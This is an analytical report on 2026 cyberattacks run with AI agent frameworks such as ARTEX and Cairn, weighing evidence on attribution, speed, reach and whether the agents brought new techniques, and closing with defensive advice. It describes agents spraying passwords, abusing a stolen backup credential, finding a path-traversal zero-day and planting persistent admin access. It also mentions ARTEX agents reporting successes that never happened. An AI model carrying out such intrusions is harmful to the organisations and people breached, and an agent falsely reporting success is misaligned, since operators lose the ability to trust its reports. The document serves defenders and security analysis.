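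According to the College Board, the intruders accessed basic account information for some users and could in some cases start a password reset. NPR's *College Board says hackers likely used AI to access student accounts* (2026) identified this information as names and email addresses. The College Board found no evidence that the intruders had reached test scores or exam content, and it did not say how many accounts they had accessed.

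The response also caused problems. The College Board disabled the affected accounts, stopped creating new ones and added a step to the login process. It also took its main financial aid form offline in the last weeks of the college application season, and had to contact universities about their deadlines.

The College Board's statement said that the attack involved "sophisticated AI tools", according to its "preliminary assessment" (Greig, 2026, *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ used to breach user accounts*). It added that attackers had recently used these tools against other major institutions. A spokesperson later told the *Times* that the breach had the "markings" of an attack with "ARTEX or similar" (Landymore, 2026, *High Schoolers Rejoice as the Company Responsible for SAT Tests Is Attacked*).

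This is better evidence than a date, because the College Board can see its own logs and has been in contact with the FBI, but it is still thin. The organisation has not said what the markings were, and "or similar" could mean any of the five frameworks CISA named, or another one. Organisations also have some reason to blame sophisticated AI, since it sounds less embarrassing than a weak password. The College Board may still be right, but "possible" is a suitable word in the title of ABC News' *College Board investigating possible AI cyberattack that exposed user data* (2026).

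### Why the tool is hard to identify

Suppose that Dana, Alder County's administrator, discovers on Tuesday morning that somebody copied the residents' records overnight. Her logs show 3,000 requests to the permit portal in ten minutes, a successful login to the forgotten test copy, and then a login from an unfamiliar address using the nightly program's key. An AI agent could have done all of this, but so could a person with an ordinary scanner and a list of common passwords.

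The frameworks are hard to identify mainly because they use the same methods as other attackers. They run on the attacker's server, so Dana sees only what they did to her systems. The absence of ARTEX's name from her logs proves little, because an operator can remove it.

An attack's speed is weaker evidence of AI use than it seems. In October 2026, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which CISA and eight other agencies co-wrote, described attackers who used automated scanners and large botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and did other work by hand. They also tried common passwords across many accounts on email servers. Their victims would have seen fast, broad and plainly automated activity from a Chinese group, all of which is possible without a language model.

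An agent might be recognizable by how it reacts to errors. A simple script sends its next request whatever the last reply was, whereas an agent reads the error message and adjusts within seconds. If Dana's logs showed hundreds of sensible adjustments in a row, faster than a person could make them, she'd have a decent reason to suspect an agent. She still wouldn't know which framework was behind it, and a well-written script can adjust to common errors too.

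Even a clear trace of ARTEX may be unrelated to the theft, because researchers and red teams also run the tool and an exposed portal attracts many visitors. Somebody may have probed Alder's website with ARTEX on Monday and found nothing, while a different intruder logged in on Tuesday with a password bought from a criminal. An investigator would have to connect the ARTEX activity to the login that led to the theft.

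Attacks carried out partly by agents and partly by people are even harder to label. If agents found the test copy and a person did the rest, the framework was involved, but calling it "an ARTEX attack" is misleading. CISA's phrase "incidents involving" frameworks covers both this case and one in which agents did nearly everything.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence comes from the attacker's own systems, as in CrowdStrike's investigation of the group it calls Vapor Panda. The group ran its AI agents from a server, the ARTEX controller, that was intermittently open to outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work and that the server also exposed the attackers' tools and files on their targets. CrowdStrike could therefore name the ARTEX framework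 and DeepSeek, one of the two language models behind it, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

Bot Mutiny noted that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer, which covered the findings, cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Much is publicly known about the tool used in that campaign, but little about the organisations it hit. For the reported attacks on the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, the public evidence about the tool consists mostly of statements by unnamed officials.

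A convincing case would match a transcript of the agent's actions to the victim's logs. For example, investigators might obtain a transcript in which an agent logs in to Alder's test site at 2:14 on Tuesday morning, finds the key and tries it on the county's cloud tenant. If Dana's logs showed the same actions at the same times from the same address, there would be little doubt that the agent was responsible.

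Evidence of this kind may exist for the government breaches. Constantin reported that SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the *Times* research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Records from such a server could link a framework to particular victims if they show what the agents did. A list of targets would be weaker evidence, because attackers list many organisations and never get into most of them.

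Investigators without access to the attacker's server can compare IP addresses. If Alder's key was used from an address that also hosted an ARTEX console that night, they have good reason to suspect the framework was involved. The date has to match closely, since many consoles disappear within days and a hosting company may soon rent the same address to someone else. Even a perfect match leaves some doubt, because the same server may also run other attack tools.

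The company that supplied the language model may also have records. ARTEX sends the model text about each step, so the provider could in principle search its records for Alder's address and find what the agent and the model sent each other during the break-in. US investigators can use a court order to demand these records from an American provider. Getting them from a Chinese provider such as DeepSeek would be much harder, and if the attackers ran the model on their own hardware, no provider would have them.

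## How much faster and wider the attacks have become

CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster and target more organisations. Little is public about the government breaches of autumn 2026, so they are a poor test of this claim. Security companies have published much more about three other campaigns that used ARTEX. The largest hit customers of ConnectWise, which makes software that IT support firms use to manage their clients' systems. Microsoft described this campaign in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). CrowdStrike investigated the other two, an espionage campaign by Vapor Panda and a campaign of thefts from South Korean financial firms.

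### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. From September 2026, the group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, including carmakers, banks, law firms and think tanks.

The first of the October attack's two parts was password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that over four days ending on 14 October, the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed to log in more than 151,000 times. The spraying was unsuccessful. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response. Most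 of the attempts therefore had no chance of working, because a locked account temporarily refuses even the right password. The attackers kept going, and 48 accounts received more than 1,000 failed attempts each.

In the second part, which began the next day, the group used a stolen credential. ConnectWise Cloud Backup copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud office service, so that customers can restore them after a loss. This requires permission to read and write almost everything in each customer's tenant. The app logs in with a machine credential that ConnectWise keeps, so customers could not have prevented the theft. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that anyone with the credential could enter every tenant that had approved the app, without a user's password or a second login step. Alder County's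 nightly copying program had a similar weakness, but its key opened only one tenant.

Storm-0940 tried to log in to more than 2,250 tenants this way. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group still gained "privileged cloud persistence at many organizations", meaning lasting control of powerful accounts. In some tenants, the agents added their own credentials and changed who held administrator roles.

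Microsoft did not publish the number of tenants breached. The best partial count comes from the security company Huntress, which had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. Huntress later reported sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 attempts that appeared to succeed (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). Jonathan Semon of Huntress cautioned that some of the apparently successful sign-ins were at tenants without the app installed, so a successful sign-in did not always give the attackers access to anything.

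Huntress's success rate of about 30% shouldn't be applied to all 2,250 tenants, because Huntress sees only part of the market and its customers may be better or worse protected than others.

### The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute

Microsoft, as quoted by Kapko, said the group had used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, at a pace of 2,900 login attempts a minute. At that rate, one attempt on each of 2,250 tenants would take about 47 seconds.

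The attack on the tenants probably took much longer. According to Kapko, failed logins peaked at 2,900 a minute during the earlier password spraying, which involved only eight organisations. Microsoft's sentence seems to combine the speed of the password spraying with the number of tenants targeted later.

Huntress's timings support this. On 15 October, it saw the attacker request access to customers' tenants between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, moving to a new tenant every few seconds. If the attacker tried all 2,250 tenants in those 141 minutes, it tried one roughly every four seconds, which fits that description. This is only a rough check, because the attacker may also have been active outside that period, but 141 minutes is about 180 times as long as 47 seconds.

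Even the slower pace was too fast for ConnectWise, which discovered the unauthorised access to its backup service's credentials two days after the sign-ins that Huntress timed. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company noticed suspicious activity on 15 October but didn't discover the access until 17 October, when it took several services offline.

It is less clear how much of this speed came from AI. IntelFusions says Huntress took the steady pace as a sign of a script working through a list of targets. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress described the attack as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" and said its data were consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can start a script and then read the results. Logging in to 2,250 tenants with the same credential is repetitive and doesn't require a language model for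 each attempt.

Large volumes of password guesses are not new either:

- In February 2025, SecurityScorecard (2025) reported a network of more than 130,000 hijacked devices that was spraying passwords at Microsoft 365 accounts.
- In July 2026, the month of ARTEX's release, attackers made about 1.5 million login attempts a day for several days, according to Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP*. That is more than 1,000 a minute around the clock, whereas Storm-0940's 151,000 failures over four days average about 26 a minute.

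Skilled attackers often guess passwords slowly to avoid lockouts and attention. Microsoft (2024) studied a network of hijacked devices that had supplied Storm-0940 with stolen passwords. In about 80% of cases, the network tried each account only once a day. Two years later, Storm-0940's password spraying with ARTEX was much faster, but Microsoft saw no sign that it achieved anything.

### Vapor Panda and the South Korean firms

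From 17 October, Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group that CrowdStrike first identified in 2021, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, a European country's presidency, and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

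CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of these organisations, then planted malware and searched for more passwords and machines. That is slightly under 4.5% of the targets, which numbered more than 200. Some of these intrusions were serious. Bot Mutiny mentions extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East.

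CrowdStrike also gave a much higher figure. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), the company said that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion in which it had "moderate confidence". The article's headline described all 140 as compromised.

The two figures probably differ because the nine are organisations where CrowdStrike could confirm what the attackers did after they got in, while the 140 include many where it inferred a break-in from weaker evidence. If some of that evidence came from the agents' own transcripts, 140 may be too high, because ARTEX agents sometimes report successes that never happened. Nine is therefore best read as a minimum, and the real number could be over a hundred.

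The campaign also provides the most direct evidence that attackers are working faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that over the past 15 years, attackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500 an hour, more than 37 times as high.

But if that rate covers the whole operation, it comes to only seven or eight commands an hour for each of 200 targets, fewer than a person can enter against one. The agents weren't especially fast for software either, sending requests no more than about once every ten seconds. Their main advantage was that they could work on many targets at once without a break.

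They also used a great deal of text. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone sent the language model about 1.4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of this was probably repeated, because an agent often has to resend its earlier notes before it can choose the next step.

A human operator still directed the agents, for example by telling them to extract administrator passwords. CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, while the team's basic mission stays the same.

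In the first campaign, AI agents looked for flaws in the services of South Korean financial firms, and the attacker stole data from some of them. CrowdStrike had not identified the attacker when it published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. Coker describes the attacker as based in China. The FBI said the attacks were financially motivated and that about 67,000 people had personal information stolen.

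This is clear evidence of harm but little evidence of scale, because the FBI counted people rather than firms, and one poorly protected database could hold 67,000 records. The number also doesn't show how many firms the agents tried before they found a way in.

### Why reach and success need separate counts

Reach is the number of organisations an attacker tries to get into, and success is the number it breaches. Success can range from logging in and finding nothing useful to taking over the whole network.

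| Campaign | Organisations tried | Signs of entry | Confirmed activity or loss | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | More than 300 in a partial count | Follow-on activity in "multiple" tenants | Kapko, Burke |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | About 140, many of them inferred | Malware at nine | The Hacker News, Kapko |
| South Korean financial firms | No count in the FBI's summary | No count in the FBI's summary | Data on about 67,000 people stolen | FBI |

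When attempts take less effort, attackers can break into more organisations even as their success rate falls. Suppose a team working by hand tries 20 organisations and breaks into four, a success rate of 20%. With agents, the same team tries 200 and breaks into nine, so its success rate falls below 5% but it has more than twice as many victims. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring, though a large number of attempts doesn't necessarily mean many victims.

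The difference also matters to the organisations on the list. If Alder County used ConnectWise's backup app and the attacker's login failed, Dana would have little to repair. If the login succeeded, she would have to check every application and administrator account for changes, because a credential the agents added can keep working after ConnectWise fixes its own systems.

Many organisations don't know at first whether an attack on them succeeded, so even failed attempts create work. ConnectWise held help sessions every two hours, day and night, and said it had shown thousands of IT support firms how to check their clients' tenants. Dustin Bolander, who runs one such firm, thinks some victims still haven't noticed. "We are never going to know how many Microsoft tenants were breached," he told Burke.

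The 13 November version of the FBI's flash said the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the text on 19 November with the wording "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" instead. The surrounding sentences are the same, so the FBI most likely corrected the claim between those dates.

The first wording could mean only that the stolen credential might have given access to those tenants, but most readers would take it to mean 2,250 break-ins. Organisations that saved the flash the day it came out may still be repeating the stronger claim.

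Some news outlets had made the same mistake three weeks earlier. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) pointed out that outlets claimed in headlines that an AI agent had "hacked" all 2,250 tenants, while Microsoft made a narrower claim in its report. Microsoft's use of the word "reach" probably contributed to the mistake.

### Less than three hours

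Microsoft said on 21 October that Storm-0940 had, in multiple instances, gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in "under three hours". This is the most quoted figure for the speed of a whole intrusion.

The FBI's flash repeated the three-hour figure three weeks later for "some intrusions". It cites the same footnote for this figure as for the 2,250 tenants, a number that came from Microsoft. The three-hour figure is therefore almost certainly Microsoft's too and doesn't count as a second observation. The FBI may have seen equally fast intrusions in its own investigations, but this sentence isn't evidence of that.

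Likewise, a warning from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that gave the three-hour figure would add evidence only if the agency had timed intrusions itself. Otherwise, readers could mistake one company's observation about one group for agreement between a company and two governments.

The figure also became less precise as others repeated it. Microsoft's "multiple instances" became "often" in Coker's article and "several of the attacks" in The Hacker News' December report. "Often" is unsupported, because Microsoft did not say how many intrusions it timed or what share took less than three hours. A company describing a new threat will naturally mention the fastest cases, and the average could be much longer.

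It is also uncertain when each attack began, because Microsoft can time an attack only from the first activity it can see or reconstruct, and the attacker may have studied the target for days before that. If some of the fast cases were ConnectWise customers, the attackers also had a head start because the stolen credential already gave them broad access.

On 25 November, Microsoft said that ARTEX "can" get from reconnaissance to lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes", according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*. This describes what the tool can do and does not show that typical attacks sped up from hours to minutes in a month.

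Human attackers could already move quickly before ARTEX. CrowdStrike reported that in 2024, two years earlier, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from first getting into a network to reaching another machine. Microsoft's research on Storm-1175, a fast ransomware group, also predates ARTEX. According to Particle News's summary of that research, the group usually took a few days to get from first access to locking the victim's files, and 24 hours at its fastest.

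None of these periods is directly comparable with Microsoft's three hours. CrowdStrike's 48 minutes leaves out the time needed to break in, and moving to a second machine doesn't necessarily give an attacker privileged access. The ransomware figure runs to the end of an attack, after the group has stolen the data. A fair test would compare how long attacks with and without agents take to get from first targeting to privileged access in similar organisations, and would include slow and failed attempts.

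Without such a comparison, the three-hour figure shows that attacks with ARTEX can be fast, but not that they are faster than attacks by skilled people. There is better evidence that attacks have become wider. Before 2026, a good human team could probably have broken into one poorly protected organisation in an afternoon, but it would have struggled to attack 200 at once.

### More groups adopt ARTEX

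By late November, ARTEX had spread to several state-backed groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it to speed up existing work, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. Four had not appeared in Microsoft's earlier public reports on ARTEX: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. Microsoft had already reported on the other two, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358, as Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes. Storm-3358 is a criminal group that began using ARTEX against financial firms in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

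Salt Typhoon was already dangerous without ARTEX. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine large telecommunications companies in 2024. ARTEX would probably help such a skilled group mainly by letting its staff attack more organisations at once. A less skilled group may gain more, since agents can do work its members cannot.

Microsoft's list can't be used to estimate the number of attacks, because a group's name doesn't show how often it used ARTEX or whether it succeeded. Adding up groups from different companies' reports is also unreliable, because each security company uses its own names. Vapor Panda could be on Microsoft's list under another name, though probably not as Storm-0940, since Kapko describes their campaigns as separate.

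In a rough count, CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October. The number nearly tripled, but some of the increase may come from better detection, because analysts had a better idea of what to look for after CrowdStrike's first report on ARTEX on 7 October. The number of new ARTEX consoles also rose sharply in the same weeks, though, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

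## Whether the tools bring new techniques or only speed

ARTEX lets attackers try far more organisations at once. CISA says the frameworks change only the speed of attacks, the number of organisations targeted and the variety of paths into each one, not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

CISA's advice depends on the claim that the frameworks speed up familiar attacks, because organisations can then rely on defences they already know and apply them sooner and more thoroughly. It tells them to "continue to apply defense-in-depth principles", which means having several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. If the frameworks brought new methods, Dana could complete CISA's whole checklist and still leave Alder County open to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre seems to share CISA's view, since it called its own alert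 *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

CISA's claim is hard to test because "vulnerability" can mean either a type of weakness, such as easily guessed passwords, or a specific flaw in one program. CISA doesn't specify which it means, and the claim holds up much better for types of weakness than for individual flaws.

### What the FBI saw attackers exploit

The best evidence for CISA's claim is in the flash on ARTEX. The FBI listed about 15 ways attackers had first got into a system and didn't describe any of them as a zero-day. They fall into roughly four groups.

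| Weakness | What the FBI saw attackers use | What it could look like at Alder County |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed or weak credentials | Easy administrator passwords, passwords readable in a web page's code, leaked logins, stolen settings for remote access | The contractor's easy password on the test copy |
| Missing checks | Services that need no login, uploads from anonymous visitors, pages that show any record a visitor asks for | A resident changes the permit number in the web address and sees a neighbour's application |
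| Known types of web flaw | Servers that treat a visitor's input as a command or a database query | A search box that runs part of what a visitor types |
| Too much trust in partners | A supplier's stolen credentials, access from a partner's cloud tenant | An engineering firm's account that can open the county's files |

None of these entry methods is new. Researchers have been writing about SQL injection, the database version of the web flaw, since 1998, for example. Once inside, the attackers also used familiar methods. They planted small programs on web servers to accept outside commands, installed free remote-control software and stole the tickets that Windows networks use to recognise logged-in users.

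Even the most elaborate attack in the FBI's flash began with an ordinary mistake, cloud credentials that somebody had left exposed. The FBI wrote that AI agents used the credentials to get in and modified the systems an organisation used to distribute its iPhone apps. Such tampering could affect everyone who installs the apps.

The FBI's December finding that the attacks link several minor misconfigurations also fits CISA's claim. Each weakness is old, but the combination may be new. An agent has time to check whether three small mistakes at a county permit office can be combined into an attack, which is probably what CISA means by a greater variety of paths. Administrators may therefore need to prioritize weaknesses by the attack paths they form together, as well as by how serious each one is on its own.

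The flash is weaker evidence about individual flaws. The FBI matched the attackers' activity to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but those entries are broad. The entry for attacks on internet-facing applications covers both long-known flaws and ones an attacker has just discovered, so a zero-day would have fitted into the FBI's table without a new catalogue entry.

The FBI also didn't say how often attackers used each method, and investigators recognise a known flaw more easily than an unknown one. The flash covers only ARTEX, while the best evidence against CISA's claim comes from Cairn.

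### The flaw that Cairn's agents found

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's security researchers found an attacker's Cairn server that anyone could open without logging in. It contained the operator's prompts and the agents' output from about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the operator gave Cairn a list of IP addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine.

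Most of the campaign failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), one operation spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on a single university's database. The agents tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that became public in 2021. In another operation, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, lab websites, archived pages and academic papers, then tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, none of which worked.

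Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the agents failed for about a day before getting into a server that ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images with AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the agents mapped the application, found an upload feature and tried to use one of its fields to place files in parts of the server that should be off limits. This worked because the field had a path traversal flaw.

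The agents took about 11 minutes to get from mapping the application to writing files on the server. Reed (2026) points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that they gained full control of the machine in a later session, and that a Dark Reading headline wrongly put this at 11 minutes.

Amazon could read the agents' steps in the server's history, so there is little doubt about what they did. It infers with "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day, because its researchers found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. The inference is strong, but somebody may have known about the flaw and kept quiet. Even then, the university would have had no update to install, and the agents would still have worked out the flaw without the operator choosing each step.

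The evidence for a second breach is weaker. In another session, the operator gave the agents a tunnel into the network of a second university that ran the same software. Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw to get in and set up the tunnel, but Greig's article presents this as fact. Amazon linked the campaign to China with only "moderate confidence", based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, timestamps in China's time zone and the choice of targets.

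CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, a week before it published its alert. Federal civilian agencies had three days to deal with the flaw, and Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) suggests other organisations could use that deadline as a benchmark. The listing confirms that attackers used the flaw, but not that AI agents discovered it.

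If CISA meant individual flaws, its claim conflicts with this case. It more likely meant types of weakness, and path traversal is a very old type that introductory web security courses cover.

The discovery also differs less from earlier attacks than the term "zero-day" suggests. If a contractor wrote Alder's permit portal for the county alone, no vendor publishes warnings about it, so any flaw in it is unknown until somebody looks. An ARTEX agent that finds a way to read a neighbour's application does much the same work as the Cairn agents did with MONAI Label. The main difference is that many organisations may run MONAI Label, so an attacker can reuse a flaw in it.

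In May 2026, before ARTEX existed, Google reported on a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with AI and planned to use on a large scale. The Next Web describes the underlying flaw as a high-level design mistake, not an error in how the program handled memory or input. Ordinary scanners struggle to find such mistakes because the program does exactly what its developer wrote.

John Hultquist of Google said that criminals with a zero-day do best to use it quickly and on a large scale, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Extortionists have to keep changing targets, so they struggle to keep a flaw secret for long. A framework that can attack many organisations at once would suit them.

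### Google's November reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, provides further evidence. Its main example is a system that the researchers named exploit_agent, which compares the code of widely used software before and after each security update, identifies the flaw that the update fixes, then writes an attack for it and launches it automatically. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

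The researchers found the system on the attackers' staging server, a machine that holds tools and stolen data. Comments in Russian on the server suggested who had written or used the code, and victims' data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group. Calling the attack the first is also a judgement, since Google can only compare it with others it knows about. Somebody still had to set the system up, and one configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for the language models.

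Unlike in the Cairn case, the AI system Exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, calls these "n-days", which are public and have an update available. Skilled attackers have long compared old and new code by hand to learn what an update fixes. Exploit_agent therefore supports CISA's view that the techniques are the same, but it also leaves organisations less time to install updates. Faisal writes that this time is shrinking to hours.

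Some organisations will have more than a few hours to respond, because a working attack is harder to write than a faulty one. After an update on 21 October fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and Google thought AI had probably written them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but ARTEX probably added little, because few people were running it in August. The August figure also covers only one month and includes attacks that had nothing to do with frameworks.

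The same report covered Cairn's use against the US aerospace industry, but journalists described that use differently. Otto wrote that Google had seen Cairn and PentAGI in activity "targeting an aerospace organization". Greig wrote of "intrusions of companies" in the sector, while DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, mentions a single intrusion. The number of organisations is therefore unclear, and Otto's wording does not establish that the targeted organisation was breached.

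None of these accounts identifies the weakness the attackers used. The aerospace case is evidence that Cairn has spread, but not that it brings new techniques. The same is true of Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described breaches carried out with Cairn. In September, Gambit Security had already documented a criminal group's use of Cairn against online retailers.

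Cairn may still be more likely than ARTEX to produce surprises. Eyal Sela, who wrote Gambit's report, told Greig that Cairn is a general-purpose problem solver with "no internal structuring for cybersecurity", which makes it less predictable. This is plausible, because a tool without a fixed routine is less likely to repeat the same steps. But at the universities, Cairn's agents put roughly 22 hours of work into the database and the password guessing, and only 11 minutes into the previously unreported flaw.

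### Whether beginners can now run complex attacks

The FBI also wrote in the flash that ARTEX lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. If that is right, the number of capable attackers could grow quickly, even if none of them uses a new technique.

The flash has no example of a beginner doing this. The Cairn case comes fairly close, because the operator supplied only a list of addresses and a goal and didn't need to know what path traversal was. But if Amazon's inference about the second university is right, the same operator also broke into another network and built a tunnel for the agents. That takes some expertise, although another AI tool could have helped.

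Google's view is similar to the FBI's. Its November report cited the "low barrier to entry" as one reason to expect more attacks with such frameworks. Two months earlier, Google had warned that AI was extending the reach of attackers with fewer resources (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). But attackers with few resources can still be skilled, so agents could help a small gang of experienced criminals a lot even if they were useless to beginners.

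Most of the known users of ARTEX are experienced groups, such as Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda. This is only weak evidence against the FBI's claim, because security companies mostly write about groups they already follow. A teenager who broke into a small business with ARTEX would probably never appear in their reports.

Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, is more cautious than the FBI. It has observed that criminals are still looking for tutors and may wait for hosted services, where someone else would run the framework and customers would pay to enter a target. Ransomware spread in a similar way when developers began renting their software to criminals who couldn't write their own.

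These views are compatible, because the FBI describes what a framework can do once it is running, while the people Flashpoint observed may not have got one running. They would have to set up the software and notice when an agent reports a false success. Setup can't be a huge obstacle, because thousands of ARTEX consoles are online, even if not all belong to attackers.

Profiting from a break-in also takes skill. A beginner who had copied the Alder residents' records would still need to find a buyer or negotiate a ransom without getting caught. The FBI is probably right that a beginner can now break into some organisations, but there is little public evidence yet that many beginners are profiting from it. Hosted services could change that fairly quickly.

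### The version of CISA's claim that survives

CISA's claim is too strong if it means the frameworks never add to the flaws attackers can use. Cairn's agents added at least one, and the history of that attack is public only because the operator forgot to protect a server. Other cases may have gone unnoticed.

In the attacks investigators have described so far, the frameworks have mostly used known techniques against known types of weakness. This is enough to justify most of CISA's checklist, because many of its measures work even when defenders don't know which flaw an attacker will use. If Dana had taken the forgotten test copy offline, it wouldn't have mattered whether its weakness was an easy password or a flaw no human had ever seen. Limiting what the nightly program's key can do would also help in either case.

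Installing updates is the main exception. It can't stop an attack on a flaw that has no update, and systems like exploit_agent leave less time to install the updates that do exist. CISA's alert partly addresses this by advising organisations that can't install an update right away to consider removing the system or adding other protections.

Whether a technique is familiar also depends on the victim. A large bank's security team has probably dealt with attackers who patiently combine small weaknesses or search custom software for unknown flaws. Some of these techniques will be new to Dana, who probably hasn't faced such attackers because people with those skills had more valuable targets to spend a week on than a county permit office.

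## Reducing what an attacker can reach

CISA's alert lists five preventive measures: putting fewer systems on the internet, installing updates in order of risk, using logins that resist phishing, giving each account as few permissions as possible, and dividing the network into separate parts. All five are older than ARTEX. The first three largely determine whether an attacker gets in, and the last two determine how far the attacker gets afterwards. The FBI's December announcement gives much of the same advice in more detail and also covers machine credentials, internal AI tools and testing.

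### Fewer systems on the internet

An attacker on the internet can't scan or log in to a system that has been taken offline or moved behind a private connection for staff. This also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which no update can do. Dana could shut down the forgotten test copy of Alder County's permit portal in a few minutes without any resident noticing.

Agents make neglected systems more dangerous. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that agents have time to go through an organisation's custom applications, forgotten subdomains, old code and even archived versions of its website. He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means leaving within reach only what people need to do their jobs.

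Archived versions of a page can remain after the original is removed, so if the test copy ever had a password in its page code, Dana would have to change that password as well as remove the site.

An organisation can only shut down systems it knows about. The FBI therefore recommends an inventory of every internet-facing application, including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support systems, old services and anything departments set up themselves. At Alder, a contractor built the test copy, so it may never have been on Dana's list. A scan from outside the network can find systems missing from the list.

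The FBI separately advises organisations to make administrative interfaces reachable only from trusted networks or through dedicated connections. These are the pages and consoles that staff use to manage cloud accounts, network devices, backups and published apps. An attacker who gets into one may gain privileged access immediately. If the test copy's administrator page had been reachable only from computers in the permit office, its easy password would have been useless to an attacker overseas.

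The FBI also recommends limiting who can use the credentials for publishing software, and turning off simple username-and-password logins on publishing systems where nobody needs them. This would make it harder for attackers to tamper with an organisation's apps, as they did in the iPhone case described in the FBI's flash.

Some systems have to stay public. Dana can't hide the permit portal because residents need it. CISA suggests protecting such systems with "compensating controls", meaning other protections that make up for the exposure. A filter that blocks suspicious requests is one example. Removing servers from the internet also does little against an attack like the one on ConnectWise's customers, where the attackers used a supplier's credential to log in to a cloud service that has to be online.

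### How Binding Operational Directive 26-04 ranks flaws

Updates, or patches, fix known flaws that attackers could use to get into a system or gain more control once inside. Tools that turn a new update into an attack within hours have made slow patching riskier. Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that FBI officials were already urging organisations in September to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching based on risk.

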